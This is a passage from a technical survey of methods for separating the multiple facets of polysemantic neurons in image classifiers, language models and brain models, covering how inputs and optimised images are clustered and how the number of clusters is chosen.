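Text has the same problem. PRISM ranks an excerpt by its average activation over 512 tokens, so an excerpt on which the neuron reaches 10 at one token and 0 elsewhere, an average of about 0.02, ranks below one on which the neuron stays at 0.1 throughout. The sentence embedding also describes the whole excerpt, although the neuron may have responded to one word of it. PRISM marks the most strongly activating tokens for the language model that writes the descriptions, but only after clustering, so the marks don't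 affect which excerpts are grouped together.

### What the dataset leaves out

These methods cannot find a facet that the dataset does not contain. Bağcı and colleagues treat this as part of the design, since whoever chooses the images also determines which concepts can appear. Kopf and colleagues list it as a limitation of PRISM, because its descriptions depend on the text collection and may miss patterns that are rare or absent there.

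*NeuronScope* shows how much the choice of text can matter. Neuron 8893 in the fifth layer of Llama-3.1-8B responds to the symbol that opens a comment in Python, to plus signs in records of code changes, and to unfinished pieces of a program. Clustering its responses to a collection of novels would find none of these. *NeuronScope* used text from a million chatbot conversations and a large collection of web pages, but notes that its results may still depend on the quality and variety of the samples.

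For image classifiers, the inputs usually come from ImageNet, which most of these networks were also trained on. The dataset therefore probably contains the facets the network learned, but not in useful proportions. A rare type of image, such as the whole school bus, might supply only one or two of the 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly, too few to form a cluster. A facet can also be missing from these top images altogether, like the flowers in Yosinski and colleagues' example.

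### Comparing inputs by activations or by an outside model

The most direct way to measure similarity between the collected inputs is to compare the activations of all the units in some layer. *Disentangling Neuron Representations With Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony et al., 2023) takes the images that activate a neuron most strongly, clusters their activations in that neuron's layer, and derives a concept vector for each cluster. This takes little extra computation, since the network computes these activations anyway.

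A layer's activations reflect everything the network detects in an image, including features that don't affect the chosen neuron. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of the photographs that activate it also contain aeroplanes or boats, which change the activations of many other units. Comparing activations therefore makes the photographs seem less alike than they are in the features the neuron responds to.

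Activations also tend to group images by class. For several neurons in ResNet-50, a large share of the 100 images that activated the neuron most strongly came from one ImageNet class, such as custard apples for neuron 143 and shoji (Japanese paper screens) for neuron 385. Images from that class had very similar activations, so when Dreyer and colleagues asked for two clusters, one contained that class and the other contained the remaining images. Neuron 1147, by contrast, responded strongly to images from many classes. None of these images had similar activations, and the clusters were mostly noise.

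Researchers can also measure similarity with a separate model, such as CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with their captions, or DINOv2, which was trained on photographs without labels. Both convert an image into a list of numbers that captures much of what a person would notice in it. Cropping the photographs first limits the comparison to the relevant part of each one. The drawback is that these models are independent of the neuron, so their output can show that two crops look alike but not whether the network treats them alike. They also add computation, because the researcher must crop every image and run a second large network on it.

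### Contribution vectors

A third measure compares inputs by how they activated the neuron. Let $q_j$ be the activation of unit $j$ in the previous layer and $a$ the neuron's activation. The gradient $\partial a/\partial q_j$ measures how quickly $a$ changes as $q_j$ changes, and multiplying it by the activation gives an estimate of how much unit $j$ added:

$$c_j = q_j\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial q_j}$$

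For a neuron that computes a weighted sum plus a constant $b$, the gradient is the weight $w_j$, so the formula gives the exact contribution $w_j q_j$. Networks that set negative values to zero but are otherwise linear behave like a weighted sum near any given input, so the formula still splits the activation exactly, apart from a constant. With smoother non-linear steps, the formula is only approximate.

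Layer-wise relevance propagation leads to the same vector. It gives each unit a share of the neuron's activation in proportion to the unit's part of the sum, $z_j = w_j q_j$:

$$R_j = \frac{z_j}{\sum_i z_i}\,a$$

If the constant $b$ is zero, then $a = \sum_i z_i$ and $R_j = w_j q_j$.

A small example shows why this measure can give different results from activations. Suppose the previous layer has three units and the neuron's weights are $(2, 2, 0)$, with $b = 0$. The third unit might respond to blue sky, which the neuron ignores. Inputs A and A′ activate the neuron through the first unit, and input B activates it through the second. A and B both contain a lot of sky.

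| Input | Previous layer's activations | Neuron's activation | Contribution vector | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 5) | 6 | (6, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| B | (0, 3, 5) | 6 | (0, 6, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| A′ | (3, 0, 0) | 6 | (6, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. For the activations of A and B it is

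$$\frac{3\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 3 + 5\cdot 5}{\sqrt{34}\,\sqrt{34}} = \frac{25}{34} \approx 0.74$$

and for A and A′ it is $9/(3\sqrt{34}) \approx 0.51$. A clustering method that used activations would therefore put A with B, because of the sky. For the contribution vectors the similarity is 0 between A and B and 1 between A and A′, so the method would put A with A′.

The last column divides each vector by its length, as Bağcı and colleagues do before clustering. A fainter version of A with activations $(1, 0, 5)$ has the contribution vector $(2, 0, 0)$, which is far from $(6, 0, 0)$ although the neuron responded for the same reason. Normalising turns both into $(1, 0, 0)$. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2(1 - \cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so distance-based clustering then depends only on the units' relative contributions, not their overall strength.

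Contribution vectors fail when units in the previous layer mix the same response types as the neuron. If the first unit in the example responded to both dogs and mazes, a dog and a maze would each give $(1, 0, 0)$, and no clustering of these vectors could separate them. Using earlier layers might help, and Dreyer and colleagues suggest clustering on contributions from several layers as future work. As with activations, a very uniform class can also distort the clusters. Neurons 614 and 1055 in ResNet-50 had many strong images of lacewings and buckeyes respectively, with nearly identical contribution vectors, and these images made the clusters differ from CLIP's grouping.

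### How PURE compared the three measures

Dreyer and colleagues tested contribution vectors against the alternatives in *PURE*, on three ImageNet classifiers of increasing depth: ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They took the 100 strongest images for each neuron in the second-to-last layer and divided them into two clusters with k-means, in three different ways:

1. by contribution vectors from the previous layer, computed on whole images;
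2. by activations in the neuron's own layer, also on whole images, following O'Mahony and colleagues;
3. by DINOv2's representation of the cropped images.

They then scored all three sets of clusters using CLIP embeddings of the crops. The distance between images $i$ and $j$ is $D_{ij} = \lVert e_i - e_j \rVert$, where $e_i$ is the embedding of crop $i$. A good clustering should have small distances within clusters and large distances between them.

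Contribution vectors gave better-separated clusters than activations in every experiment, and came close to DINOv2. The ranking held for all three networks and when Dreyer and colleagues used three, four or five clusters instead of two. Since DINOv2 had the advantage of receiving only the relevant part of each image, this is a good result for a method that uses only the network and needs one partial backward pass per image.

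In a second experiment, Dreyer and colleagues compared the distance measures without clustering. For each neuron, they took the 50 images that activated it most strongly and measured the distance between every pair using CLIP, contribution vectors and activations. The distances from contribution vectors correlated with the CLIP distances significantly better than those from activations did. This supports the explanation suggested by the toy example, that activations exaggerate differences that don't affect the neuron.

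Some of the resulting groups are easy to name. Contribution vectors separated one neuron's images into hairy dogs and mazes, another's into printed letters and orcas, and a third's into badgers and hot dogs with ketchup and mustard. The researchers chose these examples for clarity, but also showed five neurons picked at random. Two of these responded to a single concept and three to several. One of the three, neuron 141, seemed to have three facets, which two clusters could not separate properly. Five neurons are too few to estimate how common this is.

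### What a CLIP score cannot show

The CLIP score measures whether the images in a cluster are similar according to CLIP, which is not the same as whether the network uses them in the same way. The two differ for the neuron that responds to triangular shapes in toy windmills and dogs' ears. They also differ for neuron 1032, which seems to respond to lines spreading outwards from a point, while CLIP groups its images by the kind of object they show. If contribution vectors correctly keep such images together, the clustering gets a worse CLIP score.

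The score therefore favours facets that correspond to familiar objects over abstract ones. This bias works against contribution vectors when facets are abstract, so their lead over activations may be understated. The experiment also can't establish whether DINOv2 is really better than contribution vectors, because DINOv2 and CLIP may share a bias towards objects. Dreyer and colleagues treated DINOv2 as an ideal visual separation and acknowledged that they relied on these models as stand-ins for human judgement.

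Dreyer and colleagues also ask whether clustering should separate images that look different or images that the network treats differently. Grouping by the network's treatment may be better for making one synthetic image per facet, because activation maximisation works through the network's own connections and doesn't use CLIP. Someone who wants to know which kinds of photograph activate a neuron might reasonably prefer to group by appearance.

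Bağcı and colleagues score a group's coherence using the studied network's own representation at the position where each image activates the neuron most, so the score can't reflect distinctions the network doesn't represent. This avoids CLIP's bias toward objects, but the representation still includes features that don't affect the neuron.

### Measuring similarity between texts

The same choices arise with language models. PRISM compares excerpts using an outside sentence-embedding model, the equivalent of using DINOv2 on uncropped images. Kopf and colleagues evaluated 60 randomly chosen neurons from GPT-2 XL, and the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, against 0.64 for an earlier method that writes a single description. But choosing the best of five raises the score by itself. When Kopf and colleagues gave each neuron five descriptions that belonged to other neurons,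 the best one still scored 0.65. The average PRISM description also scored 0.65, about the same as the earlier method's single description. So at least one cluster per neuron usually gives a much better description, but not all five are good.

*NeuronScope* clusters explanations instead of inputs. For each neuron, a language model reads the texts that activate the neuron most strongly, with the activating tokens marked, and writes broad explanations of what the neuron responds to. It then splits them into single conditions, such as "this neuron activates when the code contains a plus sign". An embedding model turns each condition into a list of numbers, and HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, groups similar conditions. The method then rewrites the condition nearest each group's centre over up to five rounds, keeping the versions that best predict the neuron's activations on new text.

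The study applied this to 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models. It found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The study chose the neurons that were active most often, so these figures do not describe typical neurons. The rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. This is evidence that the rewriting helps, but both conditions used the same clusters, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of clustering.

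Grouping explanations should keep irrelevant parts of a text from affecting the groups, since the language model describes only what appears to have activated the neuron. However, the groups then depend on how the explanations are worded. Neuron 12085 in Llama's fifth layer received three explanations: the name "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution, and town names in general. Rolla is a town in Missouri, so these could describe one facet at different levels of generality. Facets can also disappear. The first explanation of neuron 8893 concerned words such as "calculate" and "compute", but none of its six final explanations mentions them. This facet may have been lost because HDBSCAN leaves isolated points out of every group.

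*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) applies the contribution-vector approach to text. It multiplies the model's internal representation of each strongly activating example, entry by entry, by the neuron's input weights. This gives the same $w_j q_j$ as in the image case and suppresses the parts of the representation that the neuron ignores. The method then measures the distance between every pair of examples and merges the closest ones into progressively larger groups, stopping at a distance of 0.5. Because the clusters consist of texts, a researcher can read every example in a group.

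The products $w_j q_j$ are harder to interpret in a language model than in an image classifier. The representation that feeds these neurons is the sum of contributions from many earlier layers, and its individual entries need not correspond to separate features. Rotating the representation and the weights together would leave $\sum_j w_j q_j$, and therefore the neuron's activation, unchanged, but it would change the individual products and possibly the clusters. The method therefore works best if the model's own coordinates happen to be meaningful, whereas clustering with an outside embedding doesn't depend on them.

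## Clustering optimised images from many starting points

Sorting natural inputs cannot reveal a facet that the dataset lacks. The reverse route does without a dataset at first. A researcher runs activation maximisation many times from different starting images and then groups the optima. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw many random starting images and run activation maximisation from each one with the same settings.
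2. Discard the runs that ended at a weak activation.
3. Pass each remaining optimum through the network and record its activations in some layer, or its contribution vector.
4. Group the optima by these numbers.
5. Pick one optimum to represent each group.

Recent studies that repeat the optimisation tend to stop after the first step and compare the images by eye.

### Filtering, comparing and choosing optima

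Discarding weak runs can also discard real facets. For the neuron that reaches an activation of 10 on dogs and 6 on mazes, keeping only optima with at least 80% of the best one's activation removes every maze. It is safer to compare each optimum with the neuron's activations on the photographs it responds to most strongly, because a run that ends far below those activations has probably failed.

Pixel-by-pixel comparison is a poor way to group optimised images. If two images have the same fur texture but one is shifted sideways by a few pixels, they differ at almost every pixel, although the neuron responds to both for the same reason. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) show that the space used to measure difference strongly affects which variations a search finds. For each of 77 output neurons in ResNet-50, they took one strongly activating image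 and searched for images as different from it as possible that still kept the neuron's activation high. They ran the search ten times per neuron and measured the difference at three depths. Maximising the difference in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast. Differences in a middle layer mostly affected texture and colour, and differences in a deep layer tended to affect the viewpoint or the number of objects.

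Grouping optimised images by these distances would probably emphasise the same properties, so a researcher looking for kinds of object should compare the images in a deep layer. Contribution vectors also have the advantage of leaving out features the neuron ignores.

The image with the highest activation in a group is not always the best one to show. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes optimising images from different starting points to maximise a model's prediction of activity in the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. Every run produced something like a face, but the clearest face did not have the highest activation. The study recommends inspecting the results of all the runs and choosing by eye. Choosing by eye favours familiar-looking images, so the image nearest the group's centre may be a more neutral choice.

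### How many starts it takes to find a facet

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of random starts leads to a given facet. One start misses it with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent starts all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, $n$ has to satisfy

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.02$ this gives $2.996/0.0202 \approx 148.3$, or 149 starts. The chance of missing a facet altogether is:

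| Starts | Facet captures 2% of starts | 5% of starts | 10% of starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 60% | 35% |
| 40 | 45% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 149 | 4.9% | 0.05% | below 0.001% |

Most published experiments are in the upper rows. Tausani and colleagues used ten runs per neuron, and Wang and Ponce (2022) used 40 for each kind of search in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*. Erhan and colleagues used nine. Even if all nine had reached the same optimum, up to 28% of starts could still have led to other optima, at the 95% confidence level.

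A single hit on a facet is rarely enough, because one unusual optimum looks like a failed run and HDBSCAN would leave it ungrouped. Getting at least five hits on a facet with $p = 0.02$ takes about 456 starts for a 95% chance of success. A neuron with several rare facets needs more starts. If three facets each capture 2% of starts, 149 starts hit all three at least once only about 86% of the time.

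The calculation treats $p$ as fixed, but $p$ depends on how the researcher runs the search. *Feature Visualization* explains that rescaling the gradient, for example to slow down changes in fine detail, doesn't move the peaks but can change how many starting points lead to each one. A facet that is rare under one setting may therefore be common under another. If no starting point leads to a facet, increasing $n$ does not help. This may be the case for the stuffed peppers, since even runs that began from photographs of them ended at whole peppers.

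The formula also requires independent starts. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes six runs per class that all began from the same noise image with the same parameters. The results still differed slightly, and the paper presents this variation as a way to explore what a neuron has learned. But the six runs sample only the area around one starting point, so their agreement is almost no evidence against a second facet elsewhere.

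### Adding a term that pushes the images apart

Instead of waiting for random starts to find different optima, a researcher can optimise a batch of images together and reward them for differing. Olah and his co-authors did this in *Feature Visualization* with a measure borrowed from style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the style of another. Let $F_{x,y,i}$ be the activation of channel $i$ at position $(x,y)$ in a layer. The Gram matrix of an image records how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places:

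$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} F_{x,y,i}\,F_{x,y,j}$$

The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the Gram matrices of every pair of images $a$ and $b$ in the batch, with each matrix written out as one long vector:

$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_a \sum_{b \ne a} \frac{\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\cdot\operatorname{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \operatorname{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert \operatorname{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

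The optimisation maximises this term together with the neuron's activation on each image.

Summing over positions discards the layout. Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. If channel 1 is active on the left and channel 2 on the right, the Gram matrix has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Swapping the sides gives the same matrix, so the two images have a similarity of 1. If both channels are active on the left, all four entries are 1, and the similarity to the first image is about 0.71. The term rewards differences in texture and in which features occur together, but not in where they occur.

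For a neuron in a middle layer (unit 97 of mixed4a), the diversity term produced four different curved patterns. For one in a later layer (unit 9 of mixed5a), it produced several kinds of ball. Olah and his co-authors note that the pressure to differ can add unrelated details, such as stray eyes, and can make the images differ in unnatural ways. The ball neuron's images, for example, do not separate footballs from golf balls or tennis balls. Olah's group thought that clustering photographs, as Wei and colleagues had done, could divide a neuron's responses more naturally, though it might reveal less about how the network behaves on different data.

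The formula can also create false clusters. GoogLeNet's activations in these layers are never negative, so the angle between two Gram vectors is at most 90°. Suppose a neuron responds equally well to a continuous range of images whose Gram vectors span the full 90°. Four images spaced evenly, at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, have pairwise similarities that add up to 3.6. Two images at each end add up to only 2, so the diversity term scores two tight pairs better than an even spread. A clustering algorithm would then find two clear groups, even though the neuron's responses are continuous.

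### The complex-cell test

In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) studied neurons that respond to a continuous range of images. Their model case comes from the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process vision. A simple cell there responds to stripes of a certain orientation, width and position, while a complex cell responds to such stripes whatever their phase, meaning the position of the light and dark bands.

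In a classic model by the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, a complex cell pools simple cells that prefer different phases. If the pooling is slightly uneven, one phase activates the cell a little more than the others, although every phase produces at least 80% of the maximum response. Activation maximisation moves towards that phase. In the test, four of six random starts ended at the same image. Someone looking at these results would mistake the complex cell for a simple cell and miss that it responds to every phase.

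Cadena and colleagues instead optimised a batch of $n$ images to maximise

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \ne j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

The first sum adds up the neuron's activation on each image. $P(x_i)$ is the probability of the image under PixelCNN++, a model of natural images, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how much realism counts. $d$ is the Euclidean distance between two images' activations in the layer before the neuron's. The last term contains only the smallest distance in the batch, so it pushes apart the two most similar images. If a batch consists of two pairs of identical images, its smallest distance is zero and this term adds nothing to the objective.

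The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between diversity and activation. Cadena and colleagues tried a series of values, doubling from 0.02 to 20.48, and kept the largest one at which the average activation stayed above a threshold, which was 80% of the maximum for the model cell. At that setting, the six images were evenly spaced over all the phases. Larger values added images that the cell responded to poorly. For a simple cell, activation dropped as $\lambda$ increased, without the long flat stretch seen for the model cell, because no other images activate a simple cell strongly.

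### What the method found in trained networks

Cadena and colleagues then applied the method to early and middle layers of VGG-19, an image classifier, with the threshold at 90%. They compared one layer, conv3_1, with the same layer in a network with random weights. All 256 channels in the trained layer tolerated more variation, so the network learned this invariance. Compared with random starts alone, the diversity term increased the smallest distance between images at least twofold, and up to a hundredfold, while reducing activation by no more than 10%. Random starts alone therefore greatly understate the invariance.

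Two kinds of invariance stood out. Some neurons detect textures, such as a dark grid on a brighter background of any colour, whatever the position and orientation of the grid lines. Others detect shapes, such as a circle in the lower half of the neuron's input area, and still respond when its size or colour changes.

Cadena and colleagues used two measurements to separate neurons that respond to textures from neurons that respond to shapes. For textures, they optimised an image twice as wide as the neuron's receptive field so that every crop would activate the neuron, then compared the activation on those crops with the activation on the diverse images. For shapes, they averaged each of the 15 possible pairs among a neuron's six diverse images and measured the activation on the averages. Averaging destroys a grid whose lines fall in different places but leaves a circle largely intact. Across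 many layers, neurons that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other.

The large texture images also show a drawback of optimising a whole channel at once. One neuron, optimised at a single position, responded to a circular pattern in the top right corner with rays pointing to the bottom left. The large image for its channel looked like a field of slanted edges, without the circle.

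At the same threshold, images optimised for ResNet-50's early layers were less diverse than those for VGG-19's. These layers also had almost no texture detectors like those in VGG-19, although both networks had learned to classify ImageNet. A neuron's range of equally good inputs therefore depends on the architecture, and findings about one network may not carry over to another.

### Varied exciting inputs for neurons in the brain

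Cadena and colleagues also used their method to study living neurons, by applying it to a network trained to predict responses in a monkey's primary visual cortex. They found the familiar simple and complex cells and concluded that there were probably no other major invariances.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, did find another one, in mice. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs, recorded thousands of neurons, and trained a network to predict each neuron's response to any image. For each neuron they found the most exciting image in the network. They then made 20 copies, added different noise to each, and optimised the copies to differ while still activating the neuron. An earlier version of the study called the results diverse exciting inputs, and the published version calls them varied exciting inputs.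 The optimisation minimised

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\!\Big(0.85 - \frac{r_i}{r_{\text{best}}},\, 0\Big) - \lambda \min_{i \ne j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

where $r_i$ is the predicted response to image $i$ and $r_{\text{best}}$ is the response to the most exciting image. An image that reaches 85% of the best response gains nothing from going higher, so after that only the differences matter. The rule applies to every image, whereas the 2018 threshold applied to the batch average and could let a weak image through.

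The next day, Ding and colleagues showed the images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied inputs evoked on average 75% of the response to the most exciting image, compared with a predicted 85%. They chose these neurons from those with highly varied inputs, but separate tests on randomly chosen neurons gave similar results. As a control, they altered the most exciting image in random directions, keeping the altered images closer to it than any of the varied inputs were. The altered images evoked only 55% as much activity as the varied inputs, so the neurons tolerate particular kinds of change rather than any small change.

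Many neurons had a two-part receptive field. They required a fixed pattern in one part but responded to any crop of a certain texture in the other. Ding and colleagues tested this description by building new images from it. These images evoked 86% as much activity as the original varied inputs, while images that filled the whole field with texture crops evoked 31% as much.

They also scored each neuron's variety on a scale where an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. Mouse neurons were spread continuously along the scale, without separate clumps of simple and complex cells.

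Each batch began near a single peak, so the search could have missed a second facet far away. Ding and colleagues repeated the optimisation from pure noise for 97 neurons, and each neuron's new images resembled its own original set much more than other neurons' sets. This makes a distant second facet less likely but does not rule one out, because the comparison measured average similarity.

### Separate facets or one continuous range

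Clustering divides a complex cell's optimised images arbitrarily. Their phases form a ring, which k-means with three groups would cut into three arcs of 120°. Rotating the cuts by any amount fits the data equally well, so another run could return three different arcs. Each arc would have its own plausible synthetic image, and a reader could not tell from the images that the borders were arbitrary.

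Wang and Ponce looked for ways to tell separate peaks from a connected range. They used a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to withstand small misleading changes to its input, and restricted the search to images from a generator trained on natural pictures. For each neuron they found one peak, then searched for images that were as different from it as possible at a chosen level of activation. Some searches began at the peak and others at random points. If the searches from random points find much more distant images than those from the peak, the neuron probably has other peaks that a search from the first one cannot reach.

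In every layer Wang and Ponce sampled, the random searches went further on average than searches starting at a peak, by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6 for neurons in the middle layers and more in late ones. They concluded that late neurons have isolated peaks, while ridges partly connect the peaks of middle-layer neurons. Near the middle-layer peaks, the image could also change a lot in some directions before the activation fell. This suggests clustering optima in late layers and mapping the range of variation in earlier ones. The conclusion assumes that a search starting at a peak can explore everything connected to it. If the searches got stuck, connected peaks would look isolated.

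Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, found connections almost everywhere between images that a network puts in the same class. They made two synthetic images that GoogLeNet classified as golf balls with near certainty. One looked partly like a golf ball, and they deliberately chose the other because it contained only fine-grained noise. Blends along the straight line between the two images gave a high loss, meaning the network lost confidence in the class. They then optimised the worst blend, moving it only at right angles to the line. The network stayed confident along the whole path joining the two original images through this new point.

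Vrabel and colleagues also found such paths between photographs, and even in an untrained network with random weights. A connecting path is therefore weak evidence that two images belong to one facet. They conjecture that the paths result from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and they sketch a proof that assumes nearby regions behave independently, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

The two studies' results differ partly because they allowed different images. Vrabel and colleagues let the path pass through images with faint patterns that a person would barely notice, and required only a confident class prediction. Wang and Ponce stayed among fairly natural images, tracked one neuron's activation, and used a network trained to ignore faint patterns. Two facets are usefully separate if activation drops clearly along every path of natural-looking images between them. In the 2016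 study, optimisation runs that started from blends of two ostrich photographs ended at one scene or the other, which suggests separate peaks under that study's regularisation.

Image priors can also change how many peaks a neuron seems to have. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) compares images optimised for the same visual neurons under two different priors, and finds that a neuron's response could appear to have one peak, several peaks or a steady slope depending on the optimisation. The study favours the simpler explanation that such neurons respond to a local feature found in very different scenes, rather than encoding unrelated concepts. Optima that look like different objects may then share the feature that drives the neuron, which is a reason to compare contribution vectors before counting groups.

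### Optima that no dataset contains

Optimisation can find inputs that are too rare for any practical dataset. Ding and colleagues searched 41 million crops of photographs for ones that their network predicted would activate each mouse neuron at 85% of the best response. Only 0.006% did, and only 37% of neurons had more than 20 such crops. These crops closely resembled the synthetic inputs but were less varied. Since the synthetic inputs also activated the living neurons, their additional variety was probably real.

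Optimisation can also expose accidental associations in the training data. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, the optimised images for the class "llama" contained the diamond-shaped mesh of metal fences. Fences often appear in photographs of llamas, but a person would probably treat them as background.

However, the search can end at inputs unlike those that occur in normal use. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) reports optimising images for individual channels of a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in steps. For one channel, the images showed butterfly-like shapes at an early step, but at later steps they became noise that changed with each random start. The optimised activations peaked at 11.7, although the channel normally operates between 2.5 and 3.5. A second channel reached 14.3 against a normal range of 3 to 5. A filter that removes weak optima would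 keep all of these images, and clustering might sort the noise into groups that do not correspond to any facet.

Stronger regularisation reduces this problem but makes it harder to tell what produced the results. *Feature Visualization* places visualisation methods on a spectrum from unconstrained optimisation to searching a dataset. Constraining the images with a model of natural pictures makes them more realistic, but it may then be unclear which details came from the neuron and which from the model. If the model is a generator that produces dogs more readily than mazes, more runs will end at dogs, and the sizes of the groups will partly reflect the generator's training data.

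If photographs that strongly activate the neuron have contribution vectors close to those of a group of optima, that group's facet occurs in practice. A group with no photographs near it could be a facet missing from the dataset or an artefact of the search, and the optima alone are not enough to tell which. If the optimised images are clear enough to suggest a subject, testing the neuron on new photographs of that subject could show which it is.

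## Choosing the number of clusters

Once each photograph, text excerpt or optimised image is represented as a list of numbers, the researcher has to choose how many groups to divide them into. Too few groups may mix two facets in one synthetic image again, while too many produce several images of the same facet, which a reader can usually notice and correct. Statisticians have no agreed definition of a cluster, so their methods for counting clusters can give different answers for the same neuron. Some of these methods cannot return a single cluster, which is the right answer for a neuron with one facet.

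### Fixing the number in advance

The simplest option is to use the same $k$ for every neuron. Nguyen and colleagues used ten, Dreyer and colleagues mostly two, and Kopf and colleagues five. This avoids tuning $k$ for each neuron and makes neurons easy to compare.

A fixed $k$ is reasonable when the goal is not to count a neuron's facets. Bağcı and colleagues measure how mixed a unit's responses are by using k-means to split the 30 images that activate it most strongly into two groups, then measuring how far apart the centres are. A unit with one facet gets a low score, so always splitting into two groups does no harm.

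A fixed $k$ can't be used to count a neuron's facets, because the researcher chooses the number in advance. That number can also be too low or too high. Two clusters were too few to separate the three apparent facets of ResNet-50's neuron 141, while ten clusters gave the bell-pepper neuron three groups of green peppers. One remedy is to set $k$ too high on purpose and then merge groups whose images look alike, but the researcher still has to decide how alike they must be.

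### Cutting a merge tree

Agglomerative clustering starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one is left. The merges form a tree in which the height of each join is the distance between the two merged clusters. Cutting the tree at a chosen height gives a set of clusters, and a higher cut gives fewer of them.

There are several ways to define the distance between two clusters, called linkages. Ward linkage merges the pair whose union adds least to the total squared distance between points and their cluster centres. O'Mahony and colleagues used Ward linkage on the 100 images that most strongly activated each neuron in a late layer of Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier, and cut every tree at a height of 15.

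In O'Mahony and colleagues' work, neuron 35 responds to apples and to sports scenes, and a net-like pattern dominates three of its images. Cutting the tree at 15 gave three clusters, while any cut between about 16 and 28 gives two. They then ran k-means with the number of clusters from the tree, so that they could drop outliers, and discarded every cluster with fewer than five images. That removed the net-like cluster, so the final count of two depended on the minimum size as well as on the threshold. The images for neuron 16, which responds to elliptical shapes, stayed in one cluster.

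The tree shows the clusters at every threshold, so a researcher can see how sensitive a split is to the choice of threshold. Neuron 35 has two clusters over a threshold range of about 12 units, but a neuron for underwater scenes has two only at thresholds between about 14 and 17.

However, the threshold is a distance in one layer's activation space, and O'Mahony and colleagues had to tune it for that layer. They found some polysemanticity in most of the neurons they analysed there. A threshold of 30 would have put even neuron 35's responses in a single cluster, so the proportion of neurons found to be polysemantic depends heavily on the threshold.

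Comparing cluster counts between two sets of directions in the same layer is safer. Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, applied the procedure to all the neurons in a layer and to its singular vectors, which are weighted combinations of neurons that follow the main directions of variation in the activations. Many neurons had at least two clusters, while most singular vectors had one. A different threshold would change both sets of counts but probably not reverse this difference.

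Another weakness of merge trees is that the algorithm never undoes a merge, so a small change in the data can alter an early merge and everything that follows from it.

### The silhouette score

The silhouette score measures how well a given division fits, so a researcher can try several values of $k$ and keep the one with the highest score. For point $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other points in its cluster, and $b_i$ its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

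$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

A score near 1 means the point lies well inside its cluster, and 0 means it is on a border. A point alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention. The score for the whole division is the average over all points.

The six numbers 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 clearly form two groups. The table compares this grouping with one that also puts the 2 in a group of its own.

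| Point | $a$, two clusters | $b$ | $s$ | $a$, three clusters | $b$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 11 | 0.86 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 9 | 0.83 | alone | – | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 9 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 8 | 0.81 |
| 11 | 1 | 10 | 0.90 | 1 | 9 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 11 | 0.86 | 1.5 | 10 | 0.85 |
| Average | | | **0.87** | | | **0.51** |

The average silhouette score is highest at two clusters, which is correct. It is also highest at two clusters for the evenly spaced numbers 0 to 5, which have no groups. Dividing them into $\{0,1,2\}$ and $\{3,4,5\}$ gives the points on each side scores of 0.63, 0.67 and 0.25, from the outermost inward, for an average of 0.51. Dividing them into three pairs gives 0.60 for each of the two end points and 0.33 for the other four, for an average of 0.42. The score of 0.51 is even above 0.5, a common threshold for reasonable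 structure.

The silhouette score is undefined for a single cluster, because there is no other cluster from which to compute $b_i$. If the silhouette is the only criterion, a neuron with one continuous range of responses will therefore always be split into at least two facets, even though the correct number is one.

The silhouette also favours compact, rounded groups. *An unsupervised learning approach to evaluate questionnaire data* (2023), a study of survey responses, used a different measure because long or curved groups can be more sensible. The silhouette is still useful for choosing between two, three and four clusters when there is separate evidence that the points should be divided at all.

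### The gap statistic

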